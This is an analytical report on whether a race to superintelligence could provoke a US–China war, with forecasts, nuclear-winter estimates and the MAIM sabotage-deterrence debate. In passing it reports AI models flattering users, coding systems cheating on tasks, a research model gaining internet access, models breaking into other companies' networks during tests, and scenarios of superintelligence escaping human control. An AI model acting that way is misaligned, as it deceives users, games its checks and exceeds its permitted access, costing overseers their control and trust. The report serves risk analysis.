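Game-theory models predict that rivals will cut corners on safety. Brundage argued in September 2025 that AI companies were already doing so. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each stated in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. These clauses are unusually direct evidence because the companies themselves described in advance how competition could change their behaviour.

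Brundage also pointed to shorter testing periods. In 2023 companies sometimes held a finished model back for many months before releasing it. By 2025 they were giving outside testers between a few days and a few weeks. Better testing methods could explain some of this, but Brundage reasoned that companies should then also have been fixing more problems before release, and they kept releasing models with known or easily found faults. For example, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and several coding systems cheated on the problems people gave them.

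The third sign was weak security. RAND researchers had judged that the leading companies were years away from reliably protecting their models against a capable state, although the companies expected to build extremely powerful systems within months or years. If a country raced ahead without better security, its rival might benefit from much of that work by stealing the models.

All of this shows the effect of competition between companies, most of them American, but not that fear of China caused the haste. OpenAI would want to release its models before Anthropic even if China had no AI industry, so a settlement between Washington and Beijing might leave much of the pressure to rush in place.

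Companies sometimes pause AI development. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to the company's *Managing Frontier AI Risk*, published in November, it now trains its most advanced models without a live internet connection, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

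The September pause shows that a leading company will accept some delay during intense competition. But it came after something had gone wrong and lasted 11 days, and OpenAI released a new flagship model six weeks after it ended. A harder test would be to stop for many months because of a danger the company had only predicted, while its rivals carried on. A pause that long would use up a lead of only a few months.

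### A sudden discovery in cryptography

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first, did not name the algorithms and are keeping their methods secret.

Their joint statement says the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies will switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had planned. Three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the same change. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms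 now in use. The *Financial Times* reported that the discovery does not break RSA-2048, a standard that protects online finance.

This is the clearest case so far of AI suddenly producing knowledge that could matter in a conflict between great powers. A state that could break a rival's codes might read its orders or forge them. It might also decipher old messages it had recorded, which switching to a new encryption standard would not protect. Nothing in the announcement suggests that anyone can yet break the codes protecting a government's most secret communications.

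The discovery supports two opposing arguments about how long an advantage would last. Outsiders had little or no warning, which fits the fear that AI could change the balance of power faster than a rival could respond. But two companies found weaknesses at about the same time, so neither was the only one to know. If a Chinese company is only some months behind, it may make a similar discovery before everyone has changed their codes.

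Both companies showed restraint by keeping the details from criminals when they could have published first to impress customers. That restraint could still alarm Beijing, because two American companies told Washington about a weakness they will not describe to anyone else, and Chinese officials cannot tell from the announcement whether their own codes are affected. They might reasonably assume the worst, as states in a security dilemma tend to. Publishing the method would end that uncertainty, but it would also give every other government and criminal group a way to attack systems that still use the old codes.

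### Nuclear arms control in 2026

The rivalry over AI is developing while the agreements that limited nuclear weapons are ending. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and let each inspect the other's bases, although Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. Perry World House blames the failure to extend it largely on the war in Ukraine and American worries about China's growing arsenal.

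China makes a new treaty much harder to design. If the United States wanted as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia wanted as many as the United States, no set of numbers could satisfy both unless China had no warheads. For example, if Russia had 1,550 and China had 600, the United States would want 2,150. Russia would then build up to 2,150, and the United States would want 2,750.

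Most countries have promised, under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, not to acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty's five-yearly review ended in May 2026 without an agreed document, even though the chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. It was the third review in a row to fail. In July China tested a missile over the Pacific, its third such test after one in the 1980s and another in 2024. The United States is planning a large missile defence system called Golden Dome, and France has announced that it will enlarge its arsenal.

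These governments did not need AI as a reason to build more weapons and check on each other less. But they are doing so at a time when AI could make them doubt whether their forces would survive an attack. A government that had recently inspected its rival's bases would have some facts to weigh against an alarming rumour. The United States and Russia no longer inspect each other's bases, and China never agreed to such inspections.

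Perry World House also describes the few days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, when Indian aircraft struck deep inside Pakistan. The fighting shows that a nuclear arsenal does not always prevent air strikes on the country that owns it, so it might not prevent strikes on that country's data centres either. But India was not trying to destroy something that Pakistan thought would decide its future, and it had long experience of limited clashes with Pakistan.

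### What outsiders cannot see

Evidence about the most capable AI becomes public late. Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries in cryptography with models that nobody outside the companies could use, and the public learned of the discoveries only when the companies chose to announce them. Epoch AI's comparison of data centres cannot show whether either owner has found a better way to train AI.

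Speeches and strategies also do not show what leaders privately believe. Trump may call the danger a hoax because he thinks it is one, or because he does not want to slow American companies down. Xi Jinping may agree with the essay in *Qiushi*, or may have approved a secret programme. Leaders could change their minds after a single briefing, so even their true present views would be a poor guide to what they would do in a crisis.

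The United States is much easier to observe than China. American officials argue in public, companies publish reports on their own failures, and reporters have sources inside the military. This could make the American role in the race look larger than it is. If China had a secret project to build superintelligence, Ó hÉigeartaigh's search of the public record might not have found it, although a very large project would be hard to hide completely.

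The same imbalance affects what the public knows about accidents. The false report about the Chinese ship stayed out of the news for months, until four people talked to CNN. If a Chinese analyst had made the same mistake about an American ship and an officer had caught it in time, the outside world would probably never have heard.

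## Estimates of how likely such a war is and how much it would destroy

A war over superintelligence could end human civilisation only if several things happened in turn. One government would have to fear that its rival was about to win the race, one of them would have to attack, the fighting would have to turn nuclear, and the survivors would have to be unable to recover. Forecasters have estimated parts of this sequence, but the main surveys cover Taiwan, nuclear war and AI separately, so any figure for the whole sequence involves a good deal of guesswork.

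### War between the United States and China

Most forecasts of such a war concern Taiwan. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. The median expert put the chance of China invading Taiwan by 2030 at 25 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 19 per cent. Their estimates for fighting between China and the United States that killed at least 500 people by 2030 were 10 and 6 per cent respectively.

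McGuire and Ottinger's *Formosa* reports forecasts from the website Metaculus, where about 800 users gave a 37 per cent chance of China invading Taiwan within ten years. Metaculus users also gave a 62 per cent chance that the United States would intervene if China invaded. Together these figures imply a 23 per cent chance of a war between the two countries over Taiwan. McGuire, an experienced amateur forecaster, thinks both figures are too high and would put them at 25 and 50 per cent, which implies about a 12 per cent chance of war.

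Short-term forecasts are lower. In late November 2025, the crowd consensus in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* was a 1 per cent chance that China would invade, blockade or attack Taiwan's main island in the next six months. A steady risk of 1 per cent every six months would add up to 18 per cent over ten years, about half the Metaculus figure. The two crowds may disagree, or they may expect the danger to increase as China's forces grow.

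Some surveys sound much more alarming because they count the people who predict a war instead of averaging the probabilities they give. For *Welcome to 2036*, Aylward, Engelke and colleagues at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, asked nearly 450 strategists and other experts about the next ten years. Semafor reports that 70 per cent predicted a conflict over Taiwan and more than 40 per cent predicted a world war. If every respondent had thought a Taiwan conflict was 55 per cent likely, all of them might have predicted one, so the 70 per cent figure is not the probability of a conflict.

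These answers can also change quickly. In the Atlantic Council's survey *Welcome to 2035*, 48 per cent of respondents expected somebody to use nuclear weapons within a decade. In the next year's survey, 78 per cent expected nobody to use them in a conflict, according to IFLScience's *450 experts predict what the world will be like in 2036*. The world did not obviously become that much safer in a year, so differences in wording or in who replied may explain much of the change.

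### The risk of nuclear war

Williams and colleagues also asked how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median estimate was 5 per cent for experts, 1 per cent for superforecasters and 10 per cent for 401 members of the American public. The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter saying 1 per cent or less and another quarter saying 18.5 per cent or more.

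The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* describes an earlier tournament that covered even worse outcomes. Over several months of 2022, 169 people made forecasts and tried to change each other's minds. The answers to the nuclear questions came from 88 superforecasters and 13 nuclear experts. The table combines the two studies, and its AI figures come from the tournament, as quoted by McGuire and Ottinger.

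| Event | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| China invades Taiwan by 2030 | 25% | 19% |
| US–China fighting kills at least 500 people by 2030 | 10% | 6% |
| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people by 2045 | 5% | 1% |
| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100 | 8% | 4% |
| Nuclear weapons leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity by 2100 | 12% | 2% |

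The experts are more pessimistic than the superforecasters on every question, and the gap is widest on extinction and AI. It is hard to say which group to trust. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved fairly soon, and nobody has a record of forecasting nuclear wars decades ahead. Experts know more about the weapons, but people who already worry about nuclear war may be more likely to study it. In 2005, 79 security experts surveyed gave a median 20 per cent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred, but the experts had also considered that more likely.

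Forecasters have little history to calibrate against. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) says that countries have used nuclear weapons in only one conflict, the Second World War, and that this case probably tells us little about today. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed about whether to count Hiroshima and Nagasaki as two events, one or none. One team noted that the choice could change an estimate tenfold.

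The experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues said that fighting between China and the United States would multiply their forecast of a nuclear catastrophe by 1.8, and the superforecasters said it would double theirs. Applying these multipliers to each group's median forecast raises the experts' figure from 5 to 9 per cent and the superforecasters' from 1 to 2 per cent.

McGuire similarly gives a 5 per cent chance that a US–China war over Taiwan would turn nuclear. Multiplying a 37 per cent chance of invasion by a 50 per cent chance of American intervention and this 5 per cent gives a 0.9 per cent chance of nuclear war. McGuire chose such a low figure partly because both countries would try to keep the fighting away from their own territory. An attack on data centres in Texas or Inner Mongolia would bring the fighting there on the first day, so 5 per cent may be too low for a war over superintelligence.

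When Williams and colleagues asked participants to suppose that missile submarines had become easier to detect, most did not change their forecasts. This is some evidence against the fear that better sensors would undermine deterrence, though participants may have imagined a modest improvement in detection rather than submarines no longer being able to hide. The median expert thought a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states would reduce the risk of catastrophe by a quarter, but saw only a 15 per cent chance that governments would build one.

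### What AI researchers expect

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked 1,321 of them how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. They asked another 661 how likely human inability to control AI was to cause the same outcome. Their median answer was 10 per cent and the mean was 19.4 per cent.

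These answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI of any kind. Different people answered the two questions, and mentioning loss of control may have made that outcome easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues cite an even larger effect of wording, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was worded.

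Only 15 per cent of the researchers contacted took part, and their answers predate three years of rapid progress. They are also experts in building AI, not in forecasting. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey of AI experts, found that many of them knew little about the main ideas in AI safety. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates. They may have learned something the others had missed, or they may have studied the subject because they were already worried.

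Estimates can depend heavily on how respondents are selected. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to a similar question from people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard. Their mean estimate before the event was 50.5 per cent.

### Famine after a nuclear war

Nuclear explosions over cities would start huge fires. If the soot rose into the stratosphere, where rain couldn't wash it out, it could block sunlight for years. Scientists call the resulting cold and darkness nuclear winter. In 2022 a team of climate, crop and fishery modellers estimated how many people would starve.

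| Weapons used on cities | Soot, in millions of tonnes | Killed directly | Without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The two smaller wars are between India and Pakistan. The largest is between Russia and the United States with its allies, and includes attacks on China. That war would cut harvests of the main crops by about 90 per cent within three or four years. Hunger would kill far more people than the explosions, and most of the deaths would be in countries that no bomb had hit.

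All three estimates assume that international food trade stops, that stored food runs out in the first year, and that people eat half of the grain they now feed to animals. The modellers left out emergency foods and a switch to hardier crops, which could save many lives. They also left out radioactive fallout and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would make things worse.

An attacker could run short of food even if its enemy never fired back. According to the model, 37 million tonnes of soot would cut American food supplies by about 60 per cent in the second year. The danger depends on the targets, because a strike on remote missile silos would start smaller fires than one on cities.

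### How much soot would rise

The main dispute is over how much soot the fires would send into the upper atmosphere. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress requested, compares two studies of a war with 100 small nuclear weapons. A team led by Brian Toon assumed about 11 tonnes of burnable material for every city resident and fires like the one at Hiroshima. Later work built on this study and simulated 5 million tonnes of soot in the upper atmosphere, which cooled the world by an average of 1.25°C. A team led by Jon Reisner simulated the fires using data from an American suburb. Only 0.20 to 0.24 million tonnes of soot rose above 12 kilometres, and the effect on the climate was too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

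Reisner's team also found that 5 million tonnes of soot would cause cooling of up to 2°C if it reached the stratosphere. The two sides therefore broadly agree about the effects of soot at that height, but disagree about how much would burn and how high the smoke would rise. Results based on an American suburb may not apply to a dense Asian city. Toon's team estimated that the same attack would produce 5.2 million tonnes of soot in China but only about 1.2 million in the United States.

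The National Academies committee found that uncertainty grows at every step from the explosions to the effects on society. Nobody knows how well modern buildings burn after a blast has turned them to rubble, or whether countries would share food. The committee did no modelling of its own, did not choose between the estimates, and was not asked to study fallout.

The largest war the committee considers plausible involves 2,000 warheads, less than half the number assumed in the estimate of 5.3 billion deaths. All its scenarios assume that countries fire half of their stockpiles and keep the rest in reserve. A war between China and the United States would probably be smaller than the worst case in the famine study, but it could still involve several hundred weapons. If those weapons burned cities as badly as Toon's team expects, more than a billion people might starve. If Reisner is right, most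 of the deaths would be in the countries at war.

### Why mass death is not extinction

Even in the worst famine estimate, about a billion people survive. The modellers used the population of 2010, which was 6.7 billion in the countries they studied. Australia and New Zealand would fare better than most places because their wheat crops would be damaged less, although many refugees might arrive. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament added that most of the bombs would fall in the Northern Hemisphere, and that some people live on remote Pacific islands or in the Arctic.

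In the tournament, superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of nuclear extinction was about 2 per cent of their median estimate of the chance of a nuclear catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity. For nuclear experts it was about 7 per cent. Much of the disagreement was about how severe a nuclear winter would be.

Those forecasts define extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. They do not cover a world in which millions survive but never rebuild, which would also be an existential catastrophe. A billion survivors would have a good chance of recovering, since they would still have books, tools and many people with technical skills. This is a judgement, because no society has had to recover from a disaster on that scale.

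Engineered pathogens could weaken the argument that people in remote places would survive, because people fleeing an outbreak can carry the disease with them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) warns that AI which helps researchers analyse biological data may also make harmful experiments easier. A government would have little reason to release a disease that could kill its own population, but it might develop one as a deterrent and lose control of it during a war. Superintelligence might also invent weapons that nobody has thought of, which forecasts based on nuclear weapons can't account for.

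### Multiplying the chain

The following numbers are illustrations and not forecasts. Each percentage assumes that the events above it have already happened.

| Event | Cautious | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| The race reaches a dangerous point by 2045 | 20% | 60% |
| One side attacks | 1% | 30% |
| A nuclear war kills more than 10 million people | 2% | 20% |
| Humanity never recovers | 1% | 7% |
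| **All four** | **1 in 2.5 million** | **about 1 in 400** |

The figures for nuclear war start from the one to four percentage points implied by the survey by Williams and colleagues. The pessimistic figure is much higher because an attack on a superintelligence project would hit a rival's homeland and threaten its future. The 7 per cent figure for no recovery comes from the nuclear experts in the 2022 tournament. The cautious figure is lower than the superforecasters' 2 per cent because a war that killed 10 million people could be far smaller than one that killed a tenth of humanity.

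The total depends most on the probability of a decision to attack. Replacing the cautious figure with the pessimistic one for a single step multiplies the total by 30 for an attack, 10 for nuclear war, 7 for failure to recover and 3 for a dangerous race. The range for an attack is so wide because there is little evidence. Burdette and Demelash judged the probability of a preventive war to be low but gave no number, and researchers cannot derive one from wargames.

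Someone who thinks the two sets of numbers are equally likely to be right should average the results, which gives about 1 in 800. Nearly all of that comes from the pessimistic set, so even a modest chance that it is right accounts for most of the risk. Taking the middle of the range would therefore be misleading.

Without the last step, the chance of a nuclear war that kills more than 10 million people is 0.004 per cent in the cautious case and 3.6 per cent in the pessimistic one. The pessimistic figure is high for a single cause, since the experts put the chance of nuclear catastrophe from all causes by 2045 at 5 per cent. Either the figure is too high, or the experts gave little thought to a war over AI when they answered in 2024.

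Loss of control can happen without a war, so it has a separate branch, in which the race reaches the same dangerous point but nobody attacks. If the chance that humans then permanently lose control of a superintelligence is 1 per cent in the cautious case and 20 per cent in the pessimistic one, the overall risk is 0.2 per cent and 8.4 per cent respectively. The 8.4 per cent figure lies between the AI researchers' median of 5 per cent and their mean of 16.2 per cent. The 0.2 per cent figure is a tenth of the superforecasters' 2 per cent for an AI catastrophe, which includes disasters that humanity could recover from.

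By these estimates, loss of control is at least 30 times as likely as nuclear war to end humanity's future. This is because many people would probably survive a nuclear war and could rebuild, whereas a superintelligence that had escaped control might never let survivors do so. Nuclear war looks more important to someone who mainly wants to prevent deaths in the next few decades, because it could kill billions and, in the pessimistic case, is almost half as likely as loss of control.

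### War as a risk factor

A war between great powers could endanger humanity even if no one used nuclear weapons. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "risk factor" for something that makes existential catastrophes from other causes more likely, much as smoking makes several fatal diseases more likely. The size of a risk factor is the total risk with it minus the total risk without it.

War stops rivals from cooperating and encourages them to rush dangerous technology. The United States built the first atomic bomb during World War II, partly because it feared that Germany would build one first. A government at war might give its AI developers more money and allow them less time for testing.

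McGuire tried to estimate how much an invasion of Taiwan would raise the risk from AI and pandemics by damaging cooperation between China and the United States. McGuire starts with a 10 per cent chance that AI or a pandemic kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, then assumes that people could prevent 40 per cent of this risk, that three-quarters of the prevention would need international coordination, and that 65 per cent of that would depend on China and the United States. About two percentage points of risk therefore depend on their cooperation. If an invasion reduced the prospects for cooperation by a third, the risk would rise by about 0.6 points. McGuire acknowledges that the inputs are made up, but the result is not far below the 0.9 per cent for nuclear war over Taiwan.

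The indirect effect could be even larger for existential risk. If a war between China and the United States has a 10 per cent chance of happening and would raise the chance of losing control of AI from 5 to 7 per cent, it adds 0.2 percentage points to existential risk. If the same war had a 5 per cent chance of turning nuclear, and humanity then had a 2 per cent chance of not recovering, the direct effect would add only 0.01 points.

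War could also reduce the risk from AI. If fighting over Taiwan destroyed its chip factories, developers everywhere would have less computing power, and safety researchers might gain several years to work. But the American and Chinese governments would have more reason to fear each other after the war, and they might spend those years building new factories and preparing to race again.

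## Deterrence by threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects

A government that feared losing a race to superintelligence might try to stop the leader without going to war. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in March 2025, each great power threatens to sabotage any AI project that could let a rival dominate it. Governments that believe these threats have less reason to start such a project, because they expect rivals to sabotage it before it is finished.

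### From warning to attack

If Chinese spies learned that an American company was about to let thousands of AI systems design their own successors without human researchers, China could warn the United States to stop the project. If the work continued, Chinese hackers could secretly corrupt the new model's training, and later openly attack the data centre's computers. China could then bomb the data centre or its power supply, and finally attack targets unrelated to AI. Strategists call such a sequence an escalation ladder. The United States could back down at any step, and it would make the same threats against Chinese projects.

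Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to start behaving like this without any agreement. To keep the standoff from getting out of hand, they want governments to:

- tell each other which AI projects they would attack, and how far they would go;
- watch each other closely enough to distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service;
- develop ways to disable AI projects without starting a wider war;
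- build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people;
- avoid fortifying those data centres so heavily that only a major attack could stop them.

The last condition is the strangest, because governments normally protect what they value most. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a partial precedent, since it left most American and Soviet cities open to retaliation.

### Whether MAIM already exists

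Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the great powers were already approaching this kind of standoff. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states can already do the damage that deterrence requires. The largest data centres are hard to put underground because they give off so much heat, most AI companies have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Intelligence agencies also need little encouragement to spy on a rival's technology and prepare to disrupt it.

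But the ability to sabotage a project deters a rival only if the rival has heard the threat. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, finds that neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to think in terms of such deterrence so far. American officials assume they can stay ahead, and most Chinese experts see a gradual contest. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks why nobody has seen threats or sabotage beyond export controls.

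Public statements became harsher in 2026, when Jacob Stokes listed bombing Chinese data centres as an American option and Hu Xijin called for retaliation against the American mainland. According to Gunitsky's *We're all going to die?* (2026), China's state security minister wrote in September that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. The minister complained of a danger but did not threaten to attack an AI project. The two countries can probably damage each other's AI, but neither has publicly adopted a deterrence policy based on that ability.

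### How MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which both superpowers had second-strike capability. The two work very differently.

| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | An AI project that a rival considers too dangerous |
| How visible the trigger is | Satellites and radar can usually detect a missile launch within minutes | Much of the evidence is software inside a data centre |
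| How certain the damage is | Almost certain to be devastating | Uncertain and perhaps temporary |
| Whether striking first pays | No, because the victim can still retaliate | Perhaps, if the attack works and the victim does not escalate |

Abecassis uses a standard distinction between two kinds of deterrence. Deterrence by punishment threatens an enemy with losses greater than anything it could gain, as nuclear retaliation does. Deterrence by denial persuades an enemy that its plan will fail. MAIM relies mainly on denial, at least until the attacks spread to targets outside AI.

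Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a country can own nuclear weapons for decades without using them, because the weapons cannot launch themselves. But they say a superintelligence might escape control even if its owner had no plans to attack anyone.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM does not work by retaliation, and say critics have taken the comparison with mutual assured destruction too literally. They liken MAIM instead to American attacks on Iran's nuclear programme. This example is not very reassuring, since Iran had no nuclear weapons and still has its programme.

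Another difference is that the victim of sabotage may not know who did it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the risk of sabotage makes a project less attractive whoever is responsible. This is true, but they also want early, limited attacks to show a rival how uncomfortable its project makes others. Anonymous sabotage does this poorly, because the rival has to know who is uncomfortable and why.

Biddle describes incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during routine tests. If a model did this to a Chinese AI company, Beijing might reasonably mistake the accident for American sabotage.

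### What a rival can see

Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that new algorithms and more efficient uses of data could matter as much as chips and data centres, which spies can count and photograph. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than leading American ones. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them.

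At least a dozen American laboratories were developing frontier models when Arnold wrote, some of them at several sites, so a rival would have a lot to monitor. Each country would also have a reason to make its projects look less advanced than they were, to avoid sabotage. Spying to measure a rival's progress looks much like spying to steal its work, so the monitoring could itself cause a confrontation.

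In one of Arnold's examples, Washington sees China stockpiling advanced chips and prepares to sabotage its AI projects, although China only wants to offer a nationwide cloud service. In another, American spies miss a powerful new model design, and China gets superintelligence first.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They expect fully automated AI research to take months or years to produce a superintelligence, which would give rivals time to notice. They also think the threat of sabotage would give governments a reason to accept inspections.

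Beijing could misread the purpose of an American data centre with or without a policy of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The mistake would be more likely to lead to an attack if China had adopted MAIM, because it would already have prepared its sabotage and promised to carry it out.

### How often a false alarm would occur

Suppose a government reviews the evidence about its rival's AI four times a year. If the rival is not making a bid for dominance, each review has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is, although nobody knows the real error rate. The chance of no false alarms in a decade's 40 reviews is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45 per cent, so the government has about a 55 per cent chance of considering an unnecessary strike at least once. If both countries carry out such reviews, the chance that at least one has a false alarm during the decade is about 80 per cent.

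The table shows one country's chance of at least one false alarm in ten years, if each review's errors are independent of the others.

| Chance of a false alarm at each review | Four reviews a year | Twelve reviews a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | 70% |
| 2% | 55% | 91% |
| 5% | 87% | 99.8% |

Leaders would not act on every alarm. If they attacked after one false alarm in ten, a country that held four reviews a year, each with a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm, would have about an 8 per cent chance of making an unnecessary attack within a decade. With two such countries, the chance of at least one unnecessary attack would be about 15 per cent.

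Most alarms would be false if real bids for dominance were rare. If there were a 1 per cent chance that a bid was under way at any given review, and a review detected 80 per cent of real bids, only 29 per cent of alarms would be real. If the government waited for a second, independent team to agree, 94 per cent of confirmed alarms would be real, and the chance of a confirmed false alarm over the decade would fall below 2 per cent. But requiring both teams to agree would reduce the share of real bids detected from 80 to 64 per cent. The teams would also be less independent than they seemed if they relied on the same satellite photographs or the same spy.

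Fast progress would make the choice harder. A six-month bid would span two quarterly reviews, but a three-week bid would have less than a one in four chance of coinciding with any review. Monthly reviews would catch more of the fast bids, but they would raise the chance of a false alarm over the decade from 55 to 91 per cent.

### Whether a rival would believe the threat

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that either country could carry out the threat. Mazarr later restated the argument, saying that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

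How much an attack on data centres would delay a rival depends on how concentrated the rival's computing power is. Suppose 100 equal data centres share the work of training a model. If an attacker destroys 30 of them, a training run that would have taken seven months takes ten. But if five sites hold half of the computing power, destroying them doubles the time. Hendrycks and Khoja have in mind something closer to the second case, with a few enormous sites that an attacker can easily find.

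Even an easy target may be too dangerous to attack. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear strategy of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite a similar American threat as evidence that deterrence can work without a precise threshold, since nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack. But if that threat protects the grid, it might also protect American data centres by deterring China from the sabotage that MAIM depends on.

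Missiles are even harder to use as a limited threat. Delaney points out in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that the United States apparently could not tell whether Chinese long-range missiles heading towards it carried nuclear warheads. An attack on a data centre in Texas could look like the start of a nuclear war until the missiles landed. China could avoid this risk by hiring criminals to cut cables or damage power lines, but such sabotage would do less harm and be harder to repeat once the Americans were on guard.

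China's threats would be most believable for attacks whose damage is easiest to repair, such as cyberattacks. These are already common between China and the United States, so few people would doubt a threat of another. A threat to bomb the American mainland would be much harder to believe, because carrying it out would risk nuclear war.

### Sabotage that only delays a project

Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that the attacks would work. Companies can rebuild data centres, move training to other sites or spread it across many sites. Abecassis adds that developers monitor training closely and could return to a saved copy if someone corrupted the model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In exercises that Abecassis describes, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each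 other's AI projects in secret. Both made slower progress, but neither stopped.

A project with a large enough prize can be worth continuing even if it will probably fail. Suppose success would be worth 50 times what the project costs, and would have an even chance without interference. Sabotage would have to stop the project more than 96 per cent of the time for giving up to be the better choice on average. A cautious government might give up sooner. Rehman and colleagues point out that a government that stops voluntarily loses its project, which is roughly what it would lose in an attack, so it may as well continue.

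Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a government determined to race. That government would have to spend time and money protecting its project, which would leave less for research. If rivals threatened to sabotage fully automated AI research in particular, developers might choose safer methods. And if the government kept strengthening its defences after several warnings, its rivals would at least know what it intended.

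The strongest part of this reply is that, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, mutual deterrence slows both countries, whereas an ordinary race speeds both up. A few extra years could be very valuable to safety researchers. However, a company under attack might put its best engineers to work on security and become too secretive to share what it learned about controlling AI.

Delaying a project could also become harder every year. A reader of Delaney's essay estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $4 million in five years, and a government could hide it in an ordinary-looking building. Sabotage might work against huge data centres for a while and then stop working, perhaps just as AI became most dangerous.

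### Where to draw the line

A threat works best if the other side knows what will provoke it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest fully automated AI research as a red line. Abecassis thinks this would be too late, because once AI systems can do the research, it may be only a short step from using them as ordinary programmers to using them to build a weapon that disables a nuclear arsenal.

It would also be hard to tell when a country had crossed the line, because AI's share of the research can grow a little with every new model. Strategists use the term "salami slicing" for advancing in steps too small to justify a war. A foreign government would have to judge a rival's progress from outside. Even the developer may not know in advance what its next model will be able to do, and it can often make a finished model more capable by giving it better tools.

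In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that laws often use vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence behavior. Governments could start with a rough line and clarify it in regular talks. If talks failed, a small act of sabotage would show where the line was. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Russia does not know exactly what would cause NATO to shoot one down, but the risk makes it more careful.

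Vagueness about what would trigger a response is tolerable when a mistake means losing one drone. It is much more dangerous when the response might be an attack on a nuclear-armed country's most valuable industrial sites, and that country's leaders believe they have done nothing unusual.

Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Factories and large buildings are easier to see than algorithms, so there would be fewer false alarms. But this would block many useful kinds of AI, and a limit low enough to leave a safe margin might require the United States to shut down existing data centres. China would have to threaten an attack over something American companies do openly and consider normal.

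The plan to improve visibility is also circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a state can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis objects that without inspections, the state may be unable to tell whether its rival has crossed the line, so its threat is weak. The state could instead threaten a target it can already see, such as an ordinary data centre or a port, but that would be closer to blackmail than to deterrence.

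### Whether both sides would hold back

Deterrence is stable only if neither side expects to gain by breaking it. A country that strikes first under mutual assured destruction can expect to lose its own cities, but under MAIM a country could build a superintelligence in secret and hope to finish before anyone noticed. Mazarr points out that if it succeeded, it might be able to prevent its rivals from attacking. A country could also sabotage a rival that was keeping to the rules in order to get ahead, as both countries do in Root's model.

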